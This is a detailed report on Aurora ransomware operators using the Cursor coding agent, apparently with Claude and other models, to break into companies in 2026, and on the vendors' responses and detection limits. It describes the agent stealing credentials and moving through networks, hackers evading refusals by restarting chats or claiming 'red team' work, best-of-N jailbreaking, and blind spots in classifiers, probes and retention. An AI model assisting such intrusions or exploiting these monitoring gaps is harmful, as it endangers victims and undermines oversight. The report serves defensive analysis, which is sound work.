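# How Cursor and Anthropic responded to the use of Cursor in ransomware attacks reported in August 2026

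## The attacks, and who could act on them

In the spring of 2026, a Russian-speaking ransomware group called Aurora (also spelled Aur0ra) attacked companies in Europe and the Americas using Cursor, a code editor. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many groups, including Aurora, also steal data and threaten to publish it. Cursor includes a coding agent, an AI model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. In the first chats to come to light, the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor's maker, the startup Anysphere, has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company.

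The case became public on 27 August 2026, when two security firms, Gambit Security of Tel Aviv and CloudSEK of Singapore, published reports on it. Satter read part of the hackers' chats and covered the reports for the news agency Reuters in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*. The evidence came from a server that the hackers had carelessly left open to the internet with their chats on it.

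"Aurora" may refer to both a ransomware group and its affiliates. Such groups often supply the encrypting software and the site where they publish stolen data, while affiliates carry out the attacks and share the payments with the group. CloudSEK (2026) concluded that the exposed server belonged to one such affiliate, who attacked victims directly rather than selling access to others. The affiliate's share seems to be negotiated. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) put it at 54% to 79% of a ransom. So the person using Cursor may have been a single affiliate, though Satter left open whether one hacker or several took part in the chats.

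### How a coding agent works

An ordinary chatbot returns text for the user to act on, while a coding agent can act on the model's output itself. Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to find out why a program crashes. Cursor sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a description of the actions available to it. The model returns a proposed command. Cursor runs the command and sends the output, such as a list of files or an error message, back to the model, which then proposes the next command. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that it has finished or the user steps in. Depending on the settings, commands run automatically or only after the user approves each one.

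The model only produces text, which software on the user's side turns into action. CloudSEK found the Cursor logs in the operator's home directory on a Linux machine, next to the attack tools. The operator sent everything aimed at a victim through rented relay servers, so a victim examining its network traffic would have seen a connection from one of those servers and probably nothing that pointed to Cursor or Anthropic.

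The companies behind the agent were better placed to act. Most hacking tools run without their makers' knowledge, but a coding agent has to send each instruction, and the output of each command, to the model. The text of the intrusions therefore passed through these companies' systems during the attacks, although this does not mean that anyone there read it.

The loop suits both intruders and programmers because much of their work consists of trying something, reading the error and trying again. According to the summary of Gambit's findings in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, most commands failed at the first attempt, and the agent then revised them, sometimes repeatedly. Some eventually worked, while others produced only a report of what the agent had tried. According to the trade article *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for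 Attacks on Corporate Networks*, the agent also offered alternatives suited to the network, sometimes as a numbered list for the hacker to choose from.

### What the agent did in the attacks

The hackers generally obtained access to a company's network first, then gave the agent the stolen login details or existing route in. Its tasks included connecting to the network, mapping its machines, reporting what rights a given account had, looking for passwords and trying to gain administrator rights. Sometimes the hackers named a technique or told the agent to follow a plan it had drafted earlier, and sometimes they gave only a goal. They also forbade a few of the riskier actions, such as locking users out of their accounts.

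A third security firm, Sophos, published similar findings in the autumn and added detail. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) described agents that searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little direction. In some networks they gained control of the domain, the system that governs every account and computer in a company. Sophos found that people carried out two stages themselves, the original break-in and the release of the ransomware.

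Satter's report, in which the hackers used Cursor to help break in, differs from this mostly in wording. In one log, the agent wrote "Great! VPN connected successfully!" when it entered the network of an Argentine company. (A VPN is the protected connection staff use to reach an office network from outside.) The agent made the connection, and in that sense it took part in the breach. But by Gambit's account of the campaign, the hackers supplied the credentials or the route for such a connection.

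Gambit counted hundreds of malicious operations, including credential theft and the takeover of high-value accounts, but only a handful of refusals. Its director of threat intelligence thought the agent made the hackers faster, perhaps by 30 to 50%. However, Satter could not establish how much the agent had contributed to each break-in, and Gambit warned that the same was true of its own data.

The logs record what Cursor's agent did, but nobody can tell from them which companies would have escaped without it. The affiliate was experienced and could have done a good part of the work by hand. According to CloudSEK's report, the server held exploit code for at least a dozen vulnerabilities, most of it copied from public sources, along with tools the affiliate had written or adapted. The affiliate ran the same opening sequence against every victim, and CloudSEK saw Cursor in active use only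 in the final weeks of the recorded activity.

### From the first chat to the reports

Gambit recovered 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the agent. Satter dated them from 8 April to 21 May 2026, and *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* in eSecurity Planet gave the same dates. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agent was working until 26 May. 21 May is the safer end date for the chats, since Satter had read portions of them. The later date may refer to other traces of activity or be an error.

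Extortion began while the chats were still going on. DeXpose's *Aurora Ransomware Group Targets Bayou Title, Inc* (2026) reports that on 29 April the group claimed an attack on Bayou Title, a title insurance company in Louisiana. Satter found the company among the victims in the logs. CloudSEK found that the time between the affiliate having access to a company and that company appearing on Aurora's site was barely two weeks in the fastest case and never more than a couple of months. Anyone hoping to stop an extortion by cutting off the agent had to act within that time.

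Few outsiders had heard of Aurora by then. According to The Hacker News, the security firm CYFIRMA published the first details about the group in late May, around the time of the last recovered chat.

Anthropic may have had a warning in early June. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) described how criminals had used AI agents to build malicious programs and test them against EDR products, the security software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Sophos said at the time that it had been in touch with Anthropic about its findings. In the autumn, Sophos assessed with high confidence that the group behind Aurora had used AI for the same kind of testing and had then passed similar technology to its associates. The close resemblance does not prove that these were the same people, but if they were, Anthropic had heard about part of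 their operation almost three months before the Reuters report.

The affiliate was active on the server into July, and the chat data was still online that month. CloudSEK delayed its report until 27 August so that victims Aurora had not yet publicly named could be warned first. Meanwhile, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August.

The hackers may have gone on using Cursor after 21 May, the date of the last chat that Gambit recovered. If CloudSEK's "final weeks" are the last weeks of a record that reaches into July, the affiliate was using Cursor well after that date. Sophos also recovered traces of Cursor use in late August and found models in them that the August reports had not mentioned.

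### What the victim counts measure

The reports give several totals for the victims, and they measure different things.

| Number | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 | Companies that the hackers breached with the agent's help | Satter |
| 6 | Those among the seven that Reuters could identify | Satter |
| 10 | Organisations against which the hackers used the agent | Gambit, in The Hacker News |
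| 8 | Organisations in a separate series of attacks, which Gambit links to Aurora with medium confidence | Gambit, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| More than 20 | Organisations in nine countries that one affiliate compromised between April and July, by whatever means | CloudSEK |
| 17 | Those among the 20 or more where the affiliate could work inside the network or held domain-level access | CloudSEK |
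| 33 | Victims of the whole group on a public tracker in late August | The Hacker News |

Reuters identified the six companies by reading the chats, since neither security firm had named the victims. Four are Christeyns, a maker of hygiene and cleaning products in Ghent; Teckentrup, a German garage door manufacturer; the Helideck Certification Agency in Scotland, which vets helicopter landing sites; and Bayou Title. Satter did not name the other two, an Argentine pharmaceutical distributor and an Italian manufacturer. None of the six responded to Reuters.

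The figures of seven and ten are compatible, because the hackers pointed the agent at ten organisations and got into at least seven with its help. Infosecurity Magazine calls all ten "victims", which blurs the difference between being targeted and being breached.

Gambit's ten targets probably overlap with the more than twenty that CloudSEK counted. Markovic noted that the two firms had apparently worked from the same exposed directory, and if they did, most or all of the ten should already be among CloudSEK's twenty. UltraViolet Cyber, a security company, instead described the ten as "additional" targets, which would make more than thirty in all. Nobody outside the two firms can check without the full lists of names, so the totals should not be added together. CloudSEK's figure also does not measure what AI did, because the firm did not separate the companies that the affiliate attacked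 with Cursor from the rest. CloudSEK attributed the twenty to the one affiliate, although Satter attributed them to Aurora as a whole.

None of these numbers is a total of the companies that lost data or paid. Satter could not determine whether every breach had led to data theft and an attempt at extortion. CloudSEK found four victims of the affiliate it studied, roughly one in five, on Aurora's leak site. Sophos found that three of the companies where agents had gained control of the domain later appeared there too, which is the closest figure in the public record to a count of extortion cases in which the hackers used the agent. A company's name on the site usually means that the hackers asked for money and didn't get it, so a company that paid may never appear. CloudSEK and the blockchain analysts TRM Labs traced two confirmed ransom payments and two probable ones to Aurora.

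### Cursor, Anthropic and SpaceX

The hacker used Cursor, and Cursor was a customer of Anthropic. These relationships determined most of what each company could have done.

Cursor runs the product and manages users' accounts, so it can link a user's sessions, see that the user has worked on one company's network after another, and close the account. It also decides which models to offer.

Anthropic supplies the model, so its training shaped when Claude would refuse, and it could automatically filter the requests Claude received. But a Cursor user ordinarily has an account with Cursor and not with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to block the requests or ask Cursor to deal with the user. In an earlier espionage campaign that Anthropic described, the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The attackers used Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, so Anthropic controlled both the model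 and the accounts, whereas in the Aurora case Cursor controlled the accounts.

Anysphere made the decisions at Cursor in the spring, while the hackers were using the agent. SpaceX's purchase closed on 14 August, after every attack that CloudSEK dated and twelve weeks after the last recovered chat. SpaceX had owned Cursor for thirteen days when the story broke, so any later response from Cursor would come under SpaceX's ownership. Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters.

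The only model the August reports named was Claude, although Cursor also offers GPT, Gemini and Grok. Sophos has since found, according to Markovic, that the attacks used models from Anthropic, Musk's AI company xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, as well as Cursor's own model, Composer. It also found that the hackers used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and added the others later. Sophos suggested that the change may have come as they moved from building tools to breaking into networks. That doesn't quite fit Gambit's logs, in which Claude was already working inside victims' networks in the spring. The two firms may have recovered different sessions, or the change may have been gradual.

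The Sophos findings strengthen the case that Cursor was better placed to act than Anthropic. The hackers used Cursor's own model, Composer, so Cursor was the model provider for part of the attacks. It was also the only company involved in all of the reported agent sessions. If Anthropic had blocked the hackers' requests, they could have switched to another model on Cursor's menu, as they seem to have done anyway for their own reasons. Closing their Cursor account would have cut off their access to every model on that menu at once, at least until they opened another account.

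## What Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic said and did afterwards

In news coverage up to early December 2026, Cursor did not say whether it had closed the hackers' account, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic mentioned taking any action of its own. The companies may have acted without saying so publicly.

### From 27 August to December

Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic had not answered Reuters when it published its story on 27 August, and Aurora did not answer either. Claims Journal, a trade publication for people who handle insurance claims, carried the story. As far as the story shows, Satter interviewed only Gambit employees about the case.

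A missed reply to a reporter is weak evidence of anything. Satter did not say how long the companies had to answer, or whether Gambit or CloudSEK had already told them about the chats. Companies also stay quiet on their lawyers' advice or to protect a police investigation, though nothing published suggests either here. The date matters more, because after 27 August Cursor and Anthropic almost certainly knew about the case. They had the model's name and the dates of the chats, which was enough to start looking for the account if their records went back that far.

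Later coverage included no new statements from the companies. Infosecurity Magazine summarised Gambit's findings on 28 August without a comment from any of them. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI, filed the case as incident 1661 and attached the Reuters story and a report from each of the two security firms. On 1 September the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public account of enforcement against the hackers.

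The lack of press coverage doesn't prove that nothing changed. A change made because of Aurora could appear, without the group's name, in documents that reporters seldom read, such as Cursor's changelog and terms of service or SpaceX's regulatory filings.

### Anthropic's report of 10 September

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long report on misuse of Claude, two weeks after the Reuters story. The publication date comes from a Reuters article that ThePrint also ran as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

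Anthropic wrote that the report covered activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud and biological research. In the introduction to the cyber section, however, it gave the period as the past six months. The recovered Aurora chats date from 8 April to 21 May, which is within both periods. The misuse in the report also involved Claude Sonnet, the model family that includes Aurora's Sonnet 4.5.

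This was the natural place for Anthropic to describe Aurora if it had caught the group and thought the case worth publishing. In the cyber section, Anthropic names six groups and identifies none of them as Aurora. The words "Aurora" and "Cursor" do not appear in the running text. Two of the six are Russian-speaking criminal groups, but neither fits the description of a ransomware affiliate attacking a series of European manufacturers. One targeted hotel-booking and financial platforms and then AI companies, and the other sold fake access to Claude.

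Anthropic uses its own code names for these groups, so an overlap is still conceivable. For several of them, it published indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that help others recognise the same attacker. CloudSEK, which studied the affiliate's server, could compare the traces it found there with Anthropic's lists. A match would suggest that one of the six groups was connected to Aurora.

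Even if there is no match, Anthropic may have caught the hackers and left them out of its report. It wrote that the cyber section presented only some of its cases, and that the report as a whole gave "the most notable and novel threat activity" rather than typical misuse. Aurora may not have met that standard because its method was no longer new, though the harm to the victims was serious. Anthropic had described a largely autonomous attack in November 2025, and by September 2026 it wrote that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. Aurora's hackers generally got into a network themselves and then gave the agent tasks.

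*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which Anthropic published on 3 June, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about sixteen a week. The true number is higher. Anthropic explained in the longer version of the study that it chose these accounts from a larger set because it had enough detail about what their users did.

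The 832 accounts cannot be compared directly with the six groups, because one group may use many accounts. In the September report, for example, one operator of a fake-news network rotated through 29 accounts. Even so, most bans clearly never lead to a published case. The Aurora chats began only in April, after the period covered by the June study, so nothing can be inferred from the hackers' absence from it.

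Aurora's absence from the September report also does not show whether Anthropic noticed it. The report covers six groups and includes only operations that Anthropic had disrupted, so it would omit any attack Anthropic never noticed. Anthropic may have overlooked Aurora, stopped it but thought it too ordinary to include, or still been investigating it.

A published case is even less likely because Cursor stood between the hackers and Anthropic. Most of the cases in the report end with Anthropic banning accounts. Anthropic could not ordinarily ban an individual Cursor user, and banning Cursor itself would have cut off many legitimate programmers. Anthropic wrote that it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. Cursor would have been an obvious recipient, but no public source describes Anthropic warning it about Aurora.

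An intermediary can also limit what Anthropic sees. In one of the report's biology cases, a platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of requests. Anthropic wrote that this hid the content. Nothing published on the Aurora case shows whether the hackers' requests were also under zero data retention. If they were, Anthropic would have had much less to search once the story broke.

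Criticism of the timing is fairer. Anthropic wrote in the report that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. Reuters had reported two weeks earlier that criminals had used Claude inside at least seven companies, but Anthropic did not mention this. A report of this length was probably nearly finished by 27 August, and the company may not have wanted to describe a case it had barely begun to examine. It could still have added a sentence confirming that it was looking into the case.

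Anthropic is willing to publish cases that outsiders bring to it. Two investigations in its September report began with tips, one from a group that tracks Russian mercenaries and one from OpenAI. Anthropic also admits failures in the report, including a refusal that users overcame by asking again. A later report may therefore still cover Aurora. The previous report came out in November 2025, ten months before the September one, and at the same interval the next would not appear until the summer of 2027.

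### Sophos and the malware lab

Cursor had public notice that criminals were using its product before the Reuters story. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* described the malware lab, made public in early June, that may have belonged to the people behind Aurora.

Sophos discovered the operation by accident when an unfamiliar computer appeared under one of its customers' accounts and set off alerts for malicious files in a test folder. Its analysts traced the files to a criminal who was developing attack software. The criminal had set up several virtual machines, simulated computers that run on a real one. One ran Sophos's security software, one ran its competitor CrowdStrike's, and one ran neither, as a control. The criminal used Cursor to write malicious programs, tested them on these machines and revised the ones that the security software caught.

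One AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled the core tasks and set rules for the others. Another ran the tests, and the rest wrote documentation, set up machines and helped hide the operation. They produced nearly 80 modules for more than 70 evasion techniques. The agents at first reported a high failure rate and later almost universal success, but Sophos found that the documented results did not necessarily support this. People reviewed and steered the work throughout.

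The lab also resembled the Aurora case in how the criminal described the project, as a "red team" framework. Red teams are security staff who attack a company with its permission, and Sophos thought the label was probably meant to get round Claude's safeguards. Sophos also linked the work to known ransomware and data theft.

The episode is weak evidence of how Cursor responds to outsiders, because Sophos did not mention asking Cursor for a reply. Sophos's account contains no reply from Cursor or Anthropic. The public knows that Sophos had been in touch with Anthropic because Sophos said so, and such exchanges can take place without any statement from the AI company.

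Cursor could have known about this kind of misuse in June, when Sophos published its findings. The Aurora affiliate was still compromising companies in July. If Cursor had looked in June for other accounts with the same pattern of use, it might have found the affiliate's account before some of those attacks. That assumes the affiliate was still using Cursor, which is likely but not certain, and that Cursor's staff had seen the findings.

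### Mindgard and the flaw in Cursor

Cursor's dealings with Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, are better documented. That dispute concerned a flaw in the product rather than misuse. A flaw puts Cursor's own users at risk, and Cursor can remove the danger by changing its code. Aurora's hackers did not need a flaw, because they used the agent as any customer could, against companies that may never have heard of Cursor.

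Mindgard had found that Cursor for Windows could run a malicious program hidden in a project folder as soon as a user opened the folder. The program only needed to have the same name as Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated the flaw's severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10, and said the user did not have to do anything further (*CVE-2026-63093*, 2026).

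Mindgard first tried to report the problem privately, as is usual, because this gives the maker time to prepare a fix. According to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, Mindgard's report went through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for software makers, and was closed as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and got no answer. By its count, Cursor released more than 70 versions while the flaw remained.

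Mindgard published the details in mid-July. A Cursor spokesperson then told the trade publication Dark Reading that the company was addressing the problem and would get back to Mindgard. In a statement on its forum, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and took responsibility for that.

Cursor conceded less about the flaw itself. It argued that customers share responsibility for security because they decide which projects, instructions and tools to bring into Cursor. For that reason, its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, generally excludes attacks that depend on a malicious file already being in the folder. Cursor also pointed out that the problem affected only Windows and that customers could turn on a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode.

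Mindgard rejected this in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker has not yet released a fix for). It argued that software should never silently run code just because someone opens a folder, and that Cursor was responsible for preventing this. It also complained that Cursor had responded publicly only after the details were out, more than six months after Mindgard first tried to report them.

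Cursor changed its software so that it no longer looks for Git in the open folder. In August it added this to its statement and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Some users still wanted a formal notice. In a forum thread titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, one asked for a clearer process for future disclosures. Cursor's representative called this fair feedback and promised to work on how the company communicates such issues.

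Within weeks of Mindgard going public, Cursor had answered a reporter, admitted a mistake and released a fix, so its silence on Aurora is harder to attribute to a general habit of ignoring bad news. But Mindgard had waited months for even a status update before it went public, and anyone who privately warned Cursor about misuse in the spring might have waited as long. Most of this happened before SpaceX completed its purchase, and the new owner may handle such matters differently.

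Cursor faced different pressure in the two cases. Customers worried about a flaw can threaten to stop using the product, and they have a forum in which to complain. The companies that Aurora attacked could not put that pressure on Cursor unless they happened to be customers. Cursor has not made the argument about shared responsibility in the Aurora case, where it would be weak because the attacker chose what to feed the agent and the victims had no say.

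### What a full public account would contain

Anthropic has given a much fuller account of at least one earlier attack. In November 2025 it announced that it had broken up the espionage campaign run through Claude Code. It said it had mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Fortune (2025) reported that this took ten days.

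The company gave that account itself, about an operation it could present as a success. Being open is easier then than when a reporter asks about an attack that succeeded. A complete account of Aurora would need records from both Cursor and Anthropic, and little of that information is public so far.

| Item | Status | What is public | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the companies noticed the misuse | Unknown | Reuters had contacted all three by 27 August. Nothing shows whether any of them had noticed before then. | Cursor and Anthropic |
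| How far it went | Partly known | Gambit recovered 28 chats. The number of accounts and the total number of sessions are not public. | Mainly Cursor |
| What the safeguards blocked | Partly known | The agent refused a handful of requests, and the hackers almost always got round this by starting again. No report describes a blocked account or an automatic filter that stopped them. | Cursor for accounts, Anthropic for requests to Claude |
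| Whom the companies told | Unknown | CloudSEK delayed its report so that victims could be warned. No report describes a warning to victims or the police from Cursor, SpaceX or Anthropic. | All three |
| What the companies changed | Unknown | News coverage mentions no change to Cursor or Claude because of Aurora. The fix for Mindgard's flaw does not address this kind of misuse. | Cursor and Anthropic |

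## Detecting an attack in a coding agent's traffic

It is unknown whether Cursor or Anthropic noticed the Aurora hackers before outsiders did. But the companies' documents show what data each receives from a Cursor user, how long it keeps that data and, in outline, how it looks for criminals.

### What each company receives

A Cursor user's request goes to Cursor's servers first. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor builds the final prompt there, even for users who bring their own API key (a credential that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense). Cursor then sends the prompt and its context to the company that runs the chosen model.

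Cursor and Anthropic see only what passes through the agent, not commands a hacker types in another window. Sophos found that people, not the agent, released the ransomware, so the agent's traffic may never have included the encryption of a victim's files, which is the step hardest to mistake for routine work.

| Trace | Cursor | Anthropic, for a Cursor user running Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and conversation so far | Receives it and builds the final request | Receives what Cursor sends |
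| Model's answer, with any proposed command | Passes it to the user | Generates it |
| Output of the agent's commands | Receives it when the agent continues | Receives it with the next request |
| Commands typed outside the agent | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |
| Name, email address, payment details | Collects them | Ordinarily has none |
| IP address, device, rough location | Collects them | Ordinarily sees only Cursor's servers |
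| Model's internal activity | Can read it only in models it runs itself | Can read it in Claude |

The model's answers can contain more evidence of an attack than the prompts. In the chats quoted by Claims Journal, the hacker wrote tersely and the agent supplied the detail. It proposed cracking a set of scrambled passwords. After finding a vulnerable machine at Teckentrup, it recommended a well-known malicious tool and rated the chance of success as very high. A filter that read only the hacker's messages would have missed much of this.

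Under its *Privacy Policy*, Cursor may use the account data in the table to detect fraud and abuse. It may also infer a user's location from the IP address, for example to spot an unusual login. None of this is strong evidence by itself, because a criminal can sign up under a false name, pay with somebody else's card and connect through a rented server, and many honest programmers use a VPN.

Anthropic collects IP addresses and device details from people who use Claude directly. When people use Claude through another company's product, what Anthropic learns about them depends on that product. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that companies building on Claude assign an ID to each user. Companies can choose whether to share these IDs with Anthropic, which can use them to "more precisely pinpoint violations". Anthropic asks companies to hash the IDs first, scrambling them so that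 they don't reveal who the user is. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* describes much the same option.

Anthropic has also been testing a more detailed version, a profile for each end user that a product can attach to its requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* covers three versions from 2026. The 24 March version takes the product's own identifier for the user, the 18 August version adds the sign-up date, and the 4 September version has fields for country, account status and a hashed email address. These details are optional, and *User Profiles* warns that Anthropic does not verify them.

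No public document shows whether Cursor sends Anthropic IDs or profiles. If Cursor sends neither, Anthropic receives requests from many Cursor users under one customer's name and cannot easily tell whether two suspicious sessions came from the same person.

### How long the evidence lasts

Cursor users can turn on Privacy Mode, which stops Cursor and the model providers from training on their code and puts most models under zero data retention. According to Cursor's *Security*, the setting is available to both free and paying users, so the hackers could have turned it on, but whether they did is not public.

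In May 2026, while the hackers were at work, Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* said these agreements "legally prevent providers from storing inputs or outputs". The data-use overview now says that, as an exception, model providers and Cursor itself may run classifiers to look for violations and may store conversations that the classifiers flag.

Anthropic's terms contain the same exception. Under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years. It can therefore still score a request as it arrives, but it can't later read requests that no classifier flagged.

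Anthropic keeps only a little more history for customers without such an agreement. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a limit of 30 days for ordinary API requests and answers, two years for flagged ones and seven years for the classifier scores of flagged chats. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a stricter rule for developers, under which Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except with its most capable models.

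These limits matter for Aurora because the story broke so late. Under the 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the last recovered chat, from 21 May, by about 20 June unless a classifier had flagged it or another exception applied. When Reuters published its story more than two months later, Anthropic's ability to reread the spring chats depended mostly on what its automatic systems had caught at the time, whether or not zero retention applied. But Sophos also found traces of Cursor use from late August, and any Claude requests among them could still have been within the 30 days when the story broke.

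Anthropic would have had more information to examine if the attacker had used their own API key in Cursor. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that zero retention does not apply to users who bring their own key. These users also have an account with the model provider, which the provider can examine. None of the reports on Aurora mentions such a key.

It is less clear what data Cursor had. Its privacy policy sets no fixed retention periods and lets it keep personal data as long as needed for purposes such as safety and enforcing its terms. Cursor removes a deleted account's data within 30 days, according to its *Security and Privacy Hardening*. If the hackers had Privacy Mode on, Cursor may have held account and login records but little of what they and the agent wrote. The fullest copy of the chats may well have been on the hackers' own server.

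### Scoring messages one at a time

The simplest detector is a misuse classifier that scores one request or answer at a time. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the request or stores it for review. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, reported in June that the company had introduced real-time blocking of this kind, but only on its most capable models. The blocking targets activity such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

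Those models probably did not include Sonnet 4.5, which Aurora used. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says Anthropic applies the blocking to its latest generations of Opus, a larger model than Sonnet. Cursor adds that the blocks its users see come from Anthropic's API, not from Cursor. Other classifiers may still have scored the Sonnet 4.5 chats without blocking anything.

This sort of crime is hard to detect from single messages, because much of an intrusion consists of dual-use requests, which a legitimate security tester and a criminal could make in the same words. Some are routine questions that an administrator who has just started managing a network would also ask, such as which machines are on it and what rights an account has.

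Attacks are a little easier to detect in a coding agent's traffic, because each request includes the conversation so far. A classifier judging the fiftieth request can take the previous forty-nine into account. That advantage disappears when the user opens a new chat. Aurora's hackers did this after refusals, which got them past the model's objections and also left any message-level filter without the earlier conversation.

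Attackers can also exploit the blind spot deliberately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, which means sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. The attack is obvious when the variations are viewed together, even though each may look unremarkable. The document also lists data extortion campaigns, such as Aurora's, among the patterns that show up only across many requests.

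### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe looks at the model and not at the text. While a model processes a request, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many harmful and harmless requests and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest kind, the activations form a vector *h* and the probe calculates

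score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where training has set the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. This costs very little, since the model has to compute *h* anyway. It can also work on unfamiliar wording, because a model often represents two phrasings of the same request in a similar way.

Probes read a model's activations, so only a company that runs the model can use them. Anthropic could use probes on Claude, and Cursor could use them on Composer, but Anthropic's probes would not have helped in the sessions Sophos found that used xAI's and Moonshot's models.

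What a probe catches also depends on what its makers trained it to find. A probe trained to recognise malicious intent may miss an attack if the model has accepted that the work is a legitimate test, which is what Aurora's hackers told it. One trained to recognise an activity, such as collecting passwords, should flag the attack either way, but it would also flag honest testers. Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had extended its probes to high-risk behaviour found in the study, but they did not publish how often the probes are wrong.

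### Linking sessions and investigating accounts

Aurora's activity looks far more suspicious across a whole account than in any one message. Most programmers return to the same few projects, but the hackers pointed the agent at ten organisations in about six weeks, searched for passwords in one network after another, and kept opening new chats when it refused. Cursor could link such sessions through the account. Anthropic would have needed a user ID from Cursor to do the same. With that ID, it might not have needed the text of the messages, because a long run of middling classifier scores from a single user can also be a sign of an attack.

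Linking fails when a criminal spreads the work over several accounts, or over several models whose providers do not share information. It also flags honest people such as penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems. A tester moves from one client's network to the next, as Aurora's affiliate moved between victims.

Detecting an attack also requires stored data, which is why Anthropic has required 30 days' retention since 9 June 2026 for what it calls Covered Models, those it considers a substantial step up in capability and risk. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only the Fable and Mythos models, the first of them designated that day. Sonnet 4.5 is not on the list. Even if it had been, a 30-day window would not have held all of the recovered Aurora chats at once, because they span 44 days.

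In the last step, a person reads the evidence and decides what is going on. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read the retained Covered Model data, and they need a reason, such as an automatic flag, to open a conversation. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Some platforms do not support human review. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* noted that Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, did not yet allow it for automatic safety flags.

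Investigators review cases that earlier steps or outside tips bring to them, and even then they can be misled about who is responsible. In its September misuse report, Anthropic described criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The name and payment details on such an account belong to a victim. Anthropic also wrote that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because a lone criminal with an AI model can now run a campaign that used to take a skilled team.

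An attack can also succeed before anyone reviews it. One of the intrusions in that report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A reviewer who opens the case the next morning can still limit the damage but can't prevent the break-in. Aurora's affiliate worked over weeks, which left more time for a human check.

Anthropic recommends that products built on Claude set up their own human review of flagged prompts. It is unclear whether Cursor has done so. Its documents mention risk classifiers and abuse investigations in general terms, and its security page covers protecting customers' code but not how the company finds criminals among its customers.

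### What marked the riskiest of 832 banned accounts

The best public evidence on what to look for comes from Guru and colleagues. They examined accounts that automatic safeguards and Anthropic's threat intelligence team had identified over the year of the study. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

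The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. They added these components because multiplying them, as traditional risk formulas do, would produce a score of zero whenever one component was zero, even for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. As a result, the score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

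Most of the 832 accounts used Claude for preparation, and 69% had it develop capabilities, chiefly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. Collecting stored credentials and logging in to other machines remotely were also much more common among the riskiest accounts.

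The things investigators usually look at were of little use. An attacker's technical skill and number of techniques correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28 and 0.27, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Scores also did not differ significantly between people who used a chat window, the API or a coding agent. The espionage campaign of November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let the model chain the stages of an attack together by itself.

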